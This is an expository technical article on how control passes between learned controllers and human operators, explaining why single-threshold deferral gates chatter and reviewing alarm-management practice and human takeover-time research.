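# Handover chatter and hysteresis when machines defer to people in continuous control

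## How control passes between a machine and a person during a task

Many machines that move share their controls with a person. For example, a driver takes the wheel when a car's automation reaches its limits, and a robot's supervisor takes over with a joystick when the arm is about to miss its grasp. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is called a handover. Often the person decides when it happens, but the machine can also decide by estimating how much it needs help and giving the person control when the estimate is high enough. This decision is called a deferral, and the person who receives control is called the operator. A machine that makes this decision many times a second can pass control back and forth faster than anyone can follow, a fault called chatter.

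### One-shot deferral

Most of the theory of deferral was developed for classification, a simpler problem in which nothing moves. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-ray images into healthy and diseased. "Learning to defer" also lets it pass a case to an expert.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves the best possible rule for deciding who answers. The classifier answers if its best answer is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert is on the same case. Otherwise, the expert answers. For example, a classifier that is 70% sure of its answer should hand the image to a radiologist who gets such images right 85% of the time.

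Consulting an expert usually carries a fee, which can be added to the expert's forecast error. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version for numerical forecasts. The cost of choosing forecaster k is (hₖ − y)² + βₖ, where hₖ is the forecast, y is the true value and βₖ is the fee, which is zero for the machine's own forecast. The system picks the option with the lowest expected cost. If the machine expects a squared error of 9 from itself and 4 from the expert, the system defers when the fee is 3 but not when it is 6.

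As Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, all of this treats each case as separate. The radiologist's conclusion about one patient does not affect the next patient's image. Montreuil and colleagues keep a version of this assumption even though their forecasts follow one another in time. Consulting an expert changes which forecasts the system receives, but not the quantity being forecast.

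Even when nothing is moving, cases can affect one another if experts are scarce. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with a queue, where the downside of one more referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. Cases depend on one another much more strongly once the machine is steering something.

### The control loop

Learned controllers already fly some aircraft with a pilot on board who can take over. The US defence research agency DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests, with a switch that lets the pilot toggle between human and AI control. Svan (2026) reports that on one flight the pilot handled the takeoff and then monitored while the AI flew most of the way. In tests on the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force uses for research, the crew took the controls back when the AI agent exceeded safety parameters, according to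 Aerospace America. A person works the switch in these flights, but software could work it instead.

Time runs in steps, say twenty a second. At step t, the aircraft's state sₜ consists of its altitude, speed, attitude and position relative to the runway. The policy, the machine's learned rule, turns this state into an action aₜ, a setting for the elevator, ailerons and throttle. The pilot has their own way of turning what they see into stick and throttle movements. A gate selects whose action controls the aircraft, using a score that rises as the pilot is needed more. The score might measure how uncertain the policy is, or how much the current state differs from its training data. The selected action, together with the wind and the aircraft's momentum, produces the next state sₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats. A three-minute approach has 3,600 steps, so the gate makes this selection 3,600 times.

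Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, model the same loop as a decision process. The variable dₜ indicates who acts at step t, that party's policy determines the action, and the next state depends on the present state and the action. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, describe a "novice" and an "expert" who take turns controlling one body. They note that much of the earlier work on machines that ask for help covered only the request. Their gate must also decide when to return control to the novice.

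### What one-shot deferral leaves out

In continuous control, unlike in reading separate X-rays, an error changes the situation in which the next decision is made. A poor elevator command, for example, leaves the aircraft slightly low, and whoever acts next, machine or person, has to start from there. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes how small early errors compound and become apparent only later in a run, even though the robot looks competent at every step.

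Whoever has control also determines which states the gate sees next. Suppose the aircraft sinks below its approach path, the score rises, and the gate hands control to the pilot. The score then falls because the pilot flies back onto the path. The policy is no better at handling whatever went wrong, but the low score can now lead the gate to return control to it.

The same dependence makes it harder to learn a good gate. A dataset can include both the classifier's and the radiologist's answers for the same image, but a flight log can't include both the approach the pilot flew and the one the policy would have flown from the same point.

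One-shot deferral also assumes that the expert can answer immediately. A pilot has to notice the handover, work out what the aircraft is doing, and then act. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) sets out how much time to allow for this in tests of autopilot failures. The pilot should normally get at least one second to recognise a sudden failure. In climb, cruise or descent, recovery starts three seconds after recognition. On approach, where the pilot is presumably watching closely, it starts after one second. These are conventions for certification tests of failures, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly a pilot could respond to a learned gate. At twenty steps a second, the gate would make eighty decisions in the four seconds before a pilot in climb, cruise or descent began to recover.

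In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write that a machine transferring control has to allow for response delays and for actions already under way. They add that handing a problem to a person achieves nothing if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. Some robot builders deliberately add a delay. In *I3L* (2026), a system in which people correct robots by touch or joystick, one robot shifts gradually from the policy's command to the person's over two seconds, while another obeys the person at once.

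Finally, the gate's last choice affects its next one, partly through the state, as described above, and partly through the pilot. A pilot who has been flying for the past ten seconds has a hand on the stick and an understanding of the situation, while one who has been monitoring may have neither. The same score can therefore justify leaving control with the first pilot without justifying interrupting the second. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues add that every switch puts extra mental load on the person, so if two switching patterns have equal performance and equal time under human control, the one with fewer switches is better.

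Straitouri and colleagues suggest that switching may make a person's driving or flying worse in ways that recordings of the person working alone would not predict. They therefore train their system in two stages, first on such recordings and then with the human and machine taking turns. For simplicity, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that the person and the machine each behave the same however often control changes hands. Both groups tested their methods in simulated driving, so their results do not establish how large the effect is in real operators.

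### Gates with and without memory

Write zₜ for the score at step t and gₜ for the gate's choice of who has control. A memoryless gate uses only the present score:

gₜ = f(zₜ)

A history-dependent gate also takes into account who has control already:

gₜ = f(zₜ, gₜ₋₁)

If the score is 0.55, a memoryless gate with a threshold of 0.5 gives control to the pilot, regardless of what was happening a moment ago. A history-dependent gate can leave control with whichever of the pilot or the policy is flying, because 0.55 is too weak a reason to switch.

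Straitouri and colleagues' gate is memoryless. In each state it compares the expected future cost of the machine acting with that of the person acting, and favours the lower. They took the idea from the "options" framework in reinforcement learning, where a controller commits to a course of action until a separate rule ends it. Their version has no such rule, so control moves as soon as the party in control stops being the better choice. Danesh and colleagues' gate takes the state and the novice's internal computations as input, and it also receives no direct information about who was in control one step earlier.

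Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' gate, dₜ = πₜ(sₜ, dₜ₋₁), takes the previous holder of control as an input because they penalize each change of control, and whether a choice is a change depends on who had control before. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, use this information differently, for robot arms that a policy and an operator share. Their gate compares camera images and the policy's proposed actions with a memory of successful runs. The comparison covers only the part of the task that the robot has reached while the policy has control, but it covers the whole task while the operator has control, since the operator may have finished a stage or undone one. Each direction of handover has its own thresholds.

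The distinction between the two kinds of gate depends on what the state includes. If the designer adds "who has control" to altitude, speed and the other variables, a rule that looks only at the present state becomes history-dependent. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues add this variable in their mathematics. In practice, the rule can favour leaving control where it is only if the gate receives information about who has control.

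### Trading control and blending commands

So far one side has had control at a time. This is traded control, and *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes it as "all-or-none" assistance. The alternative is to blend the two commands. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives the usual formula:

U = αUₕ + (1 − α)Uᵣ

Here Uₕ is the human's command, Uᵣ the robot's, and α a weight between 0 and 1. If the operator asks for 1 metre per second, the robot's obstacle avoidance asks for 0.4, and α is 0.7, the robot drives at 0.82. Traded control is the special case in which α can only be 0 or 1. (Some authors turn the weight round: in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), α = 1 means full robot control.)

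Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested blending on the X-62A. The F-16's existing protection against flying into the ground uses trading. When it predicts a collision, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Their system instead mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears the point where the manoeuvre could no longer save it. Far from that point, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, g-force and position, even when the pilot tried to break them.

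Blending avoids the jolt of a full handover, but both commands and their average must be sensible. If the pilot would pass a mast on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, averaging their commands equally would steer the aircraft into the mast. Singletary and colleagues could rely on a backup manoeuvre chosen for its safety. A policy that defers because it cannot handle the situation has no such command to contribute, and a pilot who was only monitoring has none for the first few seconds. This is a good reason to trade control in such cases instead of blending it, and chatter occurs mainly when control is traded. *I3L* combines the two approaches by handing over control completely through a two-second fade.

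### Autopilots, flight directors and mode displays

Pilots have traded control with machines for decades. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, explains the main aviation terms. An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces with small motors called servos. A flight director calculates the pitch and bank the aircraft needs and shows them as bars on the attitude display. The pilot can fly by hand to match the bars, or engage the autopilot to follow them.

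The flight director's bars may therefore look the same whether the autopilot or the pilot is flying. The handbook lists losing track of which one is following the bars' cues as a common pilot error.

An autopilot also has modes, each with its own behaviour. In heading mode it holds the compass heading the pilot selected and ignores the programmed route, and the handbook warns that it will go on doing so "until fuel starvation". A mode display, or annunciator, shows which modes are active and which will start automatically when a condition is met. Modes can also change without a request from the crew, for instance when the system cannot do what the current mode requires and falls back on a default. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about the mode or about who has control.

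US rules for airliners require the cockpit to show the current mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get visual and audible warnings distinct from all others in the cockpit. If the same rule covered the aircraft in the example, every handover to the pilot would set off an alarm.

### Who takes over

The party that takes over in a cockpit is a pilot, but in recent research it is often another AI model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) defines the expert in learning to defer as "a human or another model". In *Fast and Accurate* (2026), a learned gate chooses between a small, quick robot model and a large, slow one while the task runs. In *RoboDoctor* (2026), a second AI agent either corrects a robot policy's movements or issues all of them itself, and that choice stays fixed after three trial runs. Some systems have several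 layers of control. The flight-test plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) has a neural network flying, a software module that prevents collisions, automatic trips that shut off the experimental controls, and a safety pilot as the last backup.

A program is a convenient substitute for a person in experiments. Danesh and colleagues' benchmark uses simulated experts, and in the simulated part of *I3L* a person decides when to interrupt but a script makes the correction. This substitution matters for timing, because a program that receives control at one step can act competently at the next and lose control again at the step after that without difficulty. Such experiments can show whether a gate requests help at the right moments, but they provide very little evidence about whether a pilot could keep up with it.

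## Why a single confidence threshold makes control switch back and forth

If a gate uses only the current confidence score and a single threshold, control switches between the machine and the person every time the score crosses the threshold, however briefly. The score can cross often because it is noisy or because the handovers themselves raise and lower it.

### What counts as chatter

Chatter is repeated handovers in quick succession without any lasting change in the situation to justify them. Six handovers in ten seconds of steady air would be chatter. If glare on a camera raises the score for half a second during an approach, the gate may give the pilot control and take it straight back. This is a false alarm, but it isn't chatter if no more handovers follow. If the aircraft crosses three bands of turbulence, a minute apart, that the policy can't handle, control changes hands six times,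 but this isn't chatter because the pilot was needed each time.

It can be hard to judge whether a situation called for a handover. One practical test is whether fewer handovers, with about the same amount of the pilot's time, would have controlled the aircraft as well. In the steady air, either the policy or the pilot could have flown the whole ten seconds. In the turbulence, fewer handovers would have meant leaving the policy to fly in conditions it couldn't handle, or keeping the pilot busy during the calm air between.

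Similar cases occur in cloud monitoring. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) defines a transient alert as one that clears itself within a set time, and a toggling alert as one that comes and goes more than a set number of times.

Chatter also resembles Zeno behaviour in hybrid systems, which move continuously but also jump between modes. *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (2015) defines a "Zeno" execution as one with infinitely many jumps in a finite total time. The standard example is an idealised bouncing ball. If the first bounce lasts one second and each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, the ball completes infinitely many bounces in two seconds. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) traces Zeno behaviour in mode changes to using the same threshold in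 both directions, and avoids it by using two thresholds with a gap between them.

A digital gate that updates twenty times a second can make at most twenty handovers a second, so it can't show Zeno behavior, which is infinitely many switches in a finite time. The theory is still a useful warning because, with a single threshold, the gate's clock may be the only limit on how often control switches.

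### How process plants count chattering alarms

Refineries, power stations and chemical plants have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A typical plant alarm turns on when one measurement, such as a temperature, reaches a fixed trip point and turns off when the measurement falls back below it, as a memoryless gate does.

The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, defines a chattering alarm as one that goes repeatedly between alarm and normal in a short time. Wang and Chen point out in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation* that this leaves "short" undefined. To find the worst cases first, the standard suggests looking for alarms that repeat more than three times a minute. *Taming the wild alarm system*, a guide from the software company Octave, uses a threshold of at least three a minute, and Wang and Chen cite an author who requires at least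 ten.

In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands count how often the same alarm repeats within a set interval, often 60 seconds. They group each unbroken run of repeats into one cluster and record its size. They mention reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms a day, and write that an alarm was probably chattering if the operator acknowledged it with their back to the console.

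The current international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), includes chattering and fleeting alarms in what a plant should monitor. A fleeting alarm is brief but doesn't immediately repeat, so it corresponds to the single false alarm above. In its table of targets, the automation company Emerson sets the acceptable number of chattering and fleeting alarms at zero and calls for action above five.

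Wang and Chen also examine a "chattering index", which averages 1/L over all the gaps L between the start of one alarm and the start of the next. An alarm that starts every ten seconds scores 0.1 per second. The usual cutoff is 0.05, which corresponds to a gap of 20 seconds, or three alarms a minute. Because the index is an average, long gaps can offset short ones. For example, gaps of 20 and 21 seconds give 0.0488, which is below the cutoff. Wang and Chen instead propose flagging any alarm that lasts less than 20 seconds or returns within 20 seconds of clearing. Their rule detects more chatter, but it also flags fleeting alarms, so it would count a single false handover as chatter.

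*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a Chinese power station of how bad a single threshold can be. An alarm sounds when the readings of 54 temperature sensors on a generator differ by more than 8 degrees. In 24 hours it sounded 1,117 times, each time for less than six seconds. The paper attributes this to the combined measurement noise of the 54 sensors. It also cites one estimate that chattering alarms make up 10% to 60% of all alarms, and an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which the average was over 70%.

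These counts need two adjustments before they apply to a gate. An alarm that sounds and clears counts once, but a gate that gives control to a person and then returns it to the machine makes two handovers, so three alarms a minute correspond to six handovers a minute. Wang and Chen also describe chattering alarms as turning on and off without any response from operators, a criterion that doesn't fit a gate because an operator who receives control has to respond. A log of handovers therefore needs to record how often control changed, how long each side kept it, and what each side did in that time.

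### Noise near the threshold

Suppose that nothing about the flight is changing and the score merely wobbles around a fixed average. Its values have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread, and the threshold happens to lie exactly at the average. Let r be the correlation between one reading and the next. It is 0 if successive readings are unrelated and close to 1 if the score changes little from one reading to the next. The chance that the score crosses the threshold in any one step is then

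arccos(r) / π

Nyberg, Lizana and Ambjörnsson (2017), in *Zero-Crossing Statistics for Non-Markovian Time Series*, credit this result to Stephen Rice, who published it in the 1940s. A short geometrical argument explains it. Measure the score from its average, in units of its standard deviation, and write the next reading as

zₜ₊₁ = r·zₜ + √(1 − r²)·w

where w is fresh Gaussian noise with the same spread as zₜ. Now plot zₜ and w as the coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The present reading changes sign along one line through the origin, the next reading changes sign along another, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). The two readings have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. Together these wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the full circle's 2π.

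At ten readings a second and r = 0.9, the chance of a handover at each step is 0.144, which gives about 1.4 handovers a second. At r = 0.99 there are still about 0.45 a second, or 81 in a three-minute approach. Half of those would give control to the pilot, more than thirteen times a minute. That is over four times the rate at which plant engineers call an alarm chattering, even though the score changes only slightly between readings and nothing is happening to the aircraft.

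Scores are often probabilities between 0 and 1, which can't be exactly Gaussian. The formula still holds if the score is an increasing function of a Gaussian one and the threshold is at the median, because stretching or squashing the scale doesn't change when the score crosses the threshold.

Reading the same score more often makes the switching worse. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the correlation between two readings decays exponentially with the time Δ between them, r = e^(−Δ/τ), where τ is a constant. If a score follows this process and successive readings have a correlation of 0.9 at ten readings a second, τ is about 0.95 seconds. The table shows what happens when the gate reads this score at higher rates.

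| Readings per second | Correlation between successive readings | Handovers per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.979 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 14.6 |

With more frequent readings, the chance of crossing the threshold in any one step falls, but the number of steps rises faster. For short intervals arccos(r) is close to √(2Δ/τ), so four times as many readings produce about twice as many handovers. The extra handovers come from brief trips across the threshold and back that a slower gate can miss. An engineer who speeds up a gate from 10 to 50 readings a second to get a quicker response to danger more than doubles the chatter. The table also shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine the handover rate, since a value of 0.99 gives 0.45 handovers a second at 10 readings a second but 4.6 at 100.

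### Smooth scores and Rice's formula

The rise doesn't go on forever if the score is smooth, meaning that it has a well-defined rate of change at every moment. Rice's formula gives the average number of crossings for a smooth Gaussian signal and a threshold at any level. Rawat, Morone and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings*, state it in terms of the signal's correlation over time. In terms of standard deviations, it is

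crossings per second = (1/π) · (s′/s) · e^(−u²/2s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the score, s′ is the standard deviation of its rate of change, and u is the distance from the average score to the threshold. The count includes crossings in both directions.

For example, suppose the score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its rate of change has a standard deviation of 0.2 per second. If the threshold is at the score's average, control changes hands about every 1.6 seconds. This interval grows to about 2.6 seconds if the threshold is one standard deviation from the average, 12 seconds at two, and two minutes at three. Noise therefore causes serious chatter only while the score stays near the threshold.

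The sampling rate doesn't appear in Rice's formula. Over short intervals, a smooth signal's correlation falls below 1 in proportion to Δ², so arccos(r) shrinks in proportion to Δ and cancels the effect of the extra readings. The exponentially fading score in the table loses correlation in proportion to Δ, which is much faster, and its rate of change has no finite standard deviation, so Rice's formula doesn't apply to it. A real score may behave like either signal, depending on how often the gate reads it. If the score comes from a neural network that makes a slightly different error on each camera frame, it will probably look rough at the rates gates use, even if the aircraft's motion is smooth.

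An average rate also doesn't show how handovers are spaced. Rawat and colleagues examine a damped oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring with friction, under random forces. For a given threshold, the average number of upward crossings is the same at every level of friction, but their timing changes. With little friction, the weight swings regularly, so another crossing is less likely immediately after the first. With heavy friction, one long excursion above the threshold can produce several crossings close together. Two gates could therefore have the same hourly handover rate while one spreads its handovers out and the other produces them in bursts, which are harder on a pilot.

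### The feedback cycle

So far we have assumed that the score fluctuates regardless of who has control. But in flight, the pilot's corrections lower the score, so the gate returns control to the policy, which makes the situation worse again.

A single threshold can produce chatter even without noise. Suppose a fault in the policy makes the aircraft sink relative to its approach path by 2 centimetres per step, and the pilot can raise it by 3 centimetres per step. The score is the distance below the path, and the gate gives the pilot control at 10 metres or more. Starting at 9.99 metres, the aircraft moves as follows.

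| Step | Metres below the path | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99 | Policy |
| 1 | 10.01 | Pilot |
| 2 | 9.98 | Policy |
| 3 | 10.00 | Pilot |
| 4 | 9.97 | Policy |
| 5 | 9.99 | Policy |

Step 5 is the same as step 0, so the pattern repeats for as long as the fault lasts. There are four handovers in every five steps, or sixteen a second at twenty steps a second. The pilot could easily fly the aircraft back to the path, but the gate takes control away as soon as the aircraft is less than 10 metres low. The aircraft therefore stays around the threshold, although the pilot alone would have flown it up and the machine alone would have flown it down.

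A gate that checks more often makes smaller, more frequent corrections, and one that checked continuously would leave no time between handovers. Simulation software has trouble with such models. *Robust Simulation for Hybrid Systems* (2015) makes their behavior well defined by letting the simulated path go slightly past the switching boundary.

No pilot can react within a twentieth of a second, so suppose the pilot needs one second after each handover to begin the recovery. The aircraft keeps sinking during that second and reaches 10.40 metres before the pilot starts to bring it up. Fourteen steps later it is at 9.98 metres and the gate returns control to the policy, which brings it back to 10 metres in one step. The cycle now lasts 1.75 seconds, with about 34 handovers a minute to the pilot. The policy flies for only one step in every 35, so the pilot does almost all the work and is still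 constantly interrupted. In practice, a pilot might not notice losing control for a twentieth of a second and would keep pulling up, which would shorten the cycle again.

Plant engineers know this pattern too. Besides noise, Wang and colleagues list the repeated on–off action of control loops as a cause of chattering alarms, and cite an alarm that repeated every 43 minutes. They count an alarm as chattering if it repeats at a constant interval, however long. A 43-minute cycle is too slow to be chatter in the sense used here, but it could come from the same kind of loop. In another of Wang and Chen's power-station examples, the water level in a heater oscillated around its trip point. The alarm sounded 244 times in a day and had been chattering for more than six months, since the plant began operating.

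Smoothing the score reduces chatter caused by noise. In the example above, which has no noise, it would make the cycle slower and its swings larger. A designer can find out whether noise or the handovers are the cause by running a simulator with only the pilot in control for a while, then only the policy. If the score keeps crossing the threshold, the cause is noise. If it moves steadily away from the threshold, in one direction under the pilot and in the other under the policy, the handovers are causing the cycle.

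The cycle depends on the machine getting control back. In the traditional "Simplex" design for unproven controllers, a trusted backup takes over when the advanced controller is about to do something unsafe, and keeps control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that relatively little research has been done on switching back. Their system switches back, but it also retrains the neural controller after the failure. Retraining addresses the cause of the cycle, because a controller that has stopped making the error can take over again without making the state unsafe.

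Feedback and noise also reinforce each other. The feedback cycle brings the score to the threshold and holds it there, wherever the designer puts the threshold, so even a little noise adds more crossings. A designer therefore can't avoid the arccos formula's special case, where the threshold is at the average score, by moving the threshold further away.

### Is chatter harmless when handovers are free?

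If the right party has control at each moment and handovers themselves do no harm, a gate that switches sixteen times a second is only responding quickly. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, ran an experiment that tests whether frequent handovers do harm, though they designed it to find out which parts of their system mattered.

In one simulation, a humanoid robot had two policies that could each make it walk, stand and move its hands. One was more precise. The other had been trained with harder pushes and with weights on the robot's wrists, and was better at keeping it upright. Fifty times a second, the system estimated each policy's "energy", a number that is low if the policy is likely both to keep the robot on its feet for the next second and to follow the command. The system kept a running total of the inactive policy's energy advantage, never letting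 it fall below zero, and switched when the total exceeded 40 rather than as soon as the inactive policy had lower energy. A separate rule allowed a quick switch if the robot seemed likely to fall under the active policy.

In one variant, Ye and colleagues set the switching threshold to zero. When both policies seemed safe, the system switched to whichever had the lower energy at that step, as a memoryless gate would. They ran 384 episodes of 20 seconds for each condition on flat, rough and stepped ground, with the same commands and pushes for both versions.

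| Measure | With switching threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per episode | 1.85 | 31.34 |
| Tracking error, walking | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Tracking error, standing | 0.456 | 0.457 |
| Survived a push, walking | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Survived a push, standing | 95.3% | 96.4% |

Without the threshold, the average time between switches fell from about eleven seconds to about 0.6 seconds, but tracking hardly changed. Based on the survival figures, there were about six more falls while walking and four fewer while standing, out of 384 episodes each, which don't suggest consistent harm. Most of the 31 switches were unnecessary by the practical test for chatter, because a version with about two did equally well.

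A low switch count didn't require exact tuning either. With a library of four policies, halving the threshold raised the count from 2.08 to 2.91 per episode, and doubling it lowered the count to 1.57, again with almost no effect on tracking. A learned scheduler that chose among the same four policies switched 15.46 times. Its training reward covered tracking and staying upright but didn't penalize switching.

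Quick switching was sometimes right. In one run, the four-policy system switched to a more robust policy within 40 milliseconds of a push to the standing robot, then switched back 0.48 seconds later. A rule that counted any two switches within a second as chatter would have flagged this recovery.

For the robot, the objection holds up fairly well. When both sides are programs that can act competently from the first step, frequent switching need not make control worse. But it can still destabilise a system that either controller would keep stable alone. The two policies here shared a network design and training reward, which probably made them easier to swap than two unrelated controllers. Ye and colleagues measured tracking and falls, so extra wear on the joints would not show up in their results.

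Neither side of the handover was a person, so the experiment can't show that chatter is harmless to people. In the hardware demonstrations a human steered the robot remotely, but only by giving it commands, and the system still switched only between its own policies. A pilot on one side would gain or lose control every 0.6 seconds on average, and each handover takes effort. The FAA's test conventions allow at least one second just to recognise a sudden failure, so control would often move again before the pilot noticed the last change.

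## What each handover costs the operator

Unlike a robot policy, a person needs time to take over. Drivers begin to respond, on average, about one to three seconds after a car asks them to take over, but in one simulator experiment they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. A gate that takes control back sooner may interrupt operators before they can help much.

### From noticing to steady control

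A person taking over has to notice the handover, understand the situation, act, and then settle into steady control. Suppose the gate gives a pilot control during an approach. The pilot hears the alarm, looks at the instruments, works out that the aircraft is low and slow, and adds power. After a few more corrections, the aircraft is back on its path and steady.

In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues describe a similar process in drivers, with several mental and physical stages that begin when the driver looks back at the road and scans the scene.

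Studies that report a "takeover time" often end the measurement at different points in this process. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually identify this input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. Some studies stop earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues avoid that measure because it varies little between situations, perhaps because returning the hands to the wheel is mostly a reflex.

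A driver can make a deliberate input without understanding the situation. The simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore used questionnaires and eye movements to measure drivers' situational awareness and spare mental capacity, separately from their reaction times and how well they took over.

### How quickly drivers respond

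Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. They warn that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

An average is a poor guide to how much time to allow, because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers either monitor the automation or read a newspaper. Requests to take over came in normal motorway conditions, at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, and those with a newspaper were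 slower and varied more. Nothing urgent was happening, so the slowest drivers may have taken much longer than they needed to.

Drivers don't always get even the average time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond would have been more than two seconds too late.

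Asking much earlier has drawbacks too. Liang and colleagues find that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but worse again when the margin becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Similarly, lowering a gate's threshold gives the pilot more warning but also produces more unnecessary handovers.

### What happens just after a takeover

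On real roads, a dangerous situation often keeps getting worse for a moment after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged.

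They measured the danger by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Half of the closing conflicts ended within an estimated 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five.

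A short calculation explains the delay. If s is the gap, c the closing speed, and b how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + s·b / c²

With a gap s of 30 metres and a closing speed c of 6 metres per second, the time to collision is 5 seconds. It keeps falling until the braking deceleration b exceeds c²/s, which here is 1.2 metres per second squared. After touching the brake pedal, the driver therefore has to build up braking force before the time to collision starts to rise.

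Drivers often take over because they see trouble coming, and we don't know what the assistance would have done if they hadn't, so this doesn't mean that taking over made these situations more dangerous. The drivers were also unusually well prepared, since most chose the moment themselves. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, they had started to act before the assistance disengaged. An operator who receives control from a gate without warning can't start early, and will probably respond more slowly.

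The data are also of little use for studying chatter itself, because the steps Wang and Zhou took to remove recording artefacts also removed rapid switching. They required minimum periods with the assistance on and off around each takeover, and merged periods of assistance separated by less than a second.

### Acting before understanding

Pilots sometimes act within a second or two of receiving control, well before they know what is wrong. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* gives detailed timelines of two fatal accidents in which this happened.

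On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected in cruise, probably because ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Within two seconds, the aircraft had rolled 8.4 degrees to the right, and the pilot flying had said "I have the controls" and was pulling the nose up sharply. A stall warning sounded five seconds after the disconnection, and the crew first mentioned losing their speed readings at about eleven seconds. The pilot kept pulling up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic.

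On Comair flight 3272 in 1997, the autopilot was countering a left bank that kept steepening, probably because of ice on the wings. The pilots got no alert when the bank passed 25 degrees, the most the autopilot could command. The autopilot disconnected at 45 degrees. The pilots applied the correct control within one second, but in less than two seconds the bank had reached 140 degrees, 40 degrees short of upside down.

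By the usual measures, both crews took over quickly. The Air France pilot acted without understanding the problem, while the Comair pilots responded in the right direction but received control too late. Each accident involved a single disconnection with poor information, so neither is direct evidence of what repeated handovers do. But a gate that kept returning control to the machine after two or three seconds would leave a pilot very little time to diagnose a problem.

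### How long steering takes to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) contains the best-known measurements of settling. It reports results for 37 drivers in a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both drives, the driver had to steer and control the speed for one minute before the automation could come back on.

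For about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections and the car's position in its lane varied little. Both measures then rose sharply. They settled after 35 to 40 seconds, regardless of which rule had triggered the handover.

Merat and colleagues interpret the calm at the start as a delay before the drivers actually resumed control. A score based on lane position would have been low during those ten seconds, so a gate using that score could have taken control back before the driver had started to steer properly.

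Predictability seemed to help. After the regular six-minute handovers, drivers looked at the road more steadily, made more of the small steering corrections that Merat and colleagues associate with active control, and kept up their speed better. The difference in lane keeping wasn't statistically significant. Inattention may explain part of the apparent benefit, since the other rule handed over when drivers were looking away. A chattering gate would be hard to predict and might also hand over while the operator was busy with something else.

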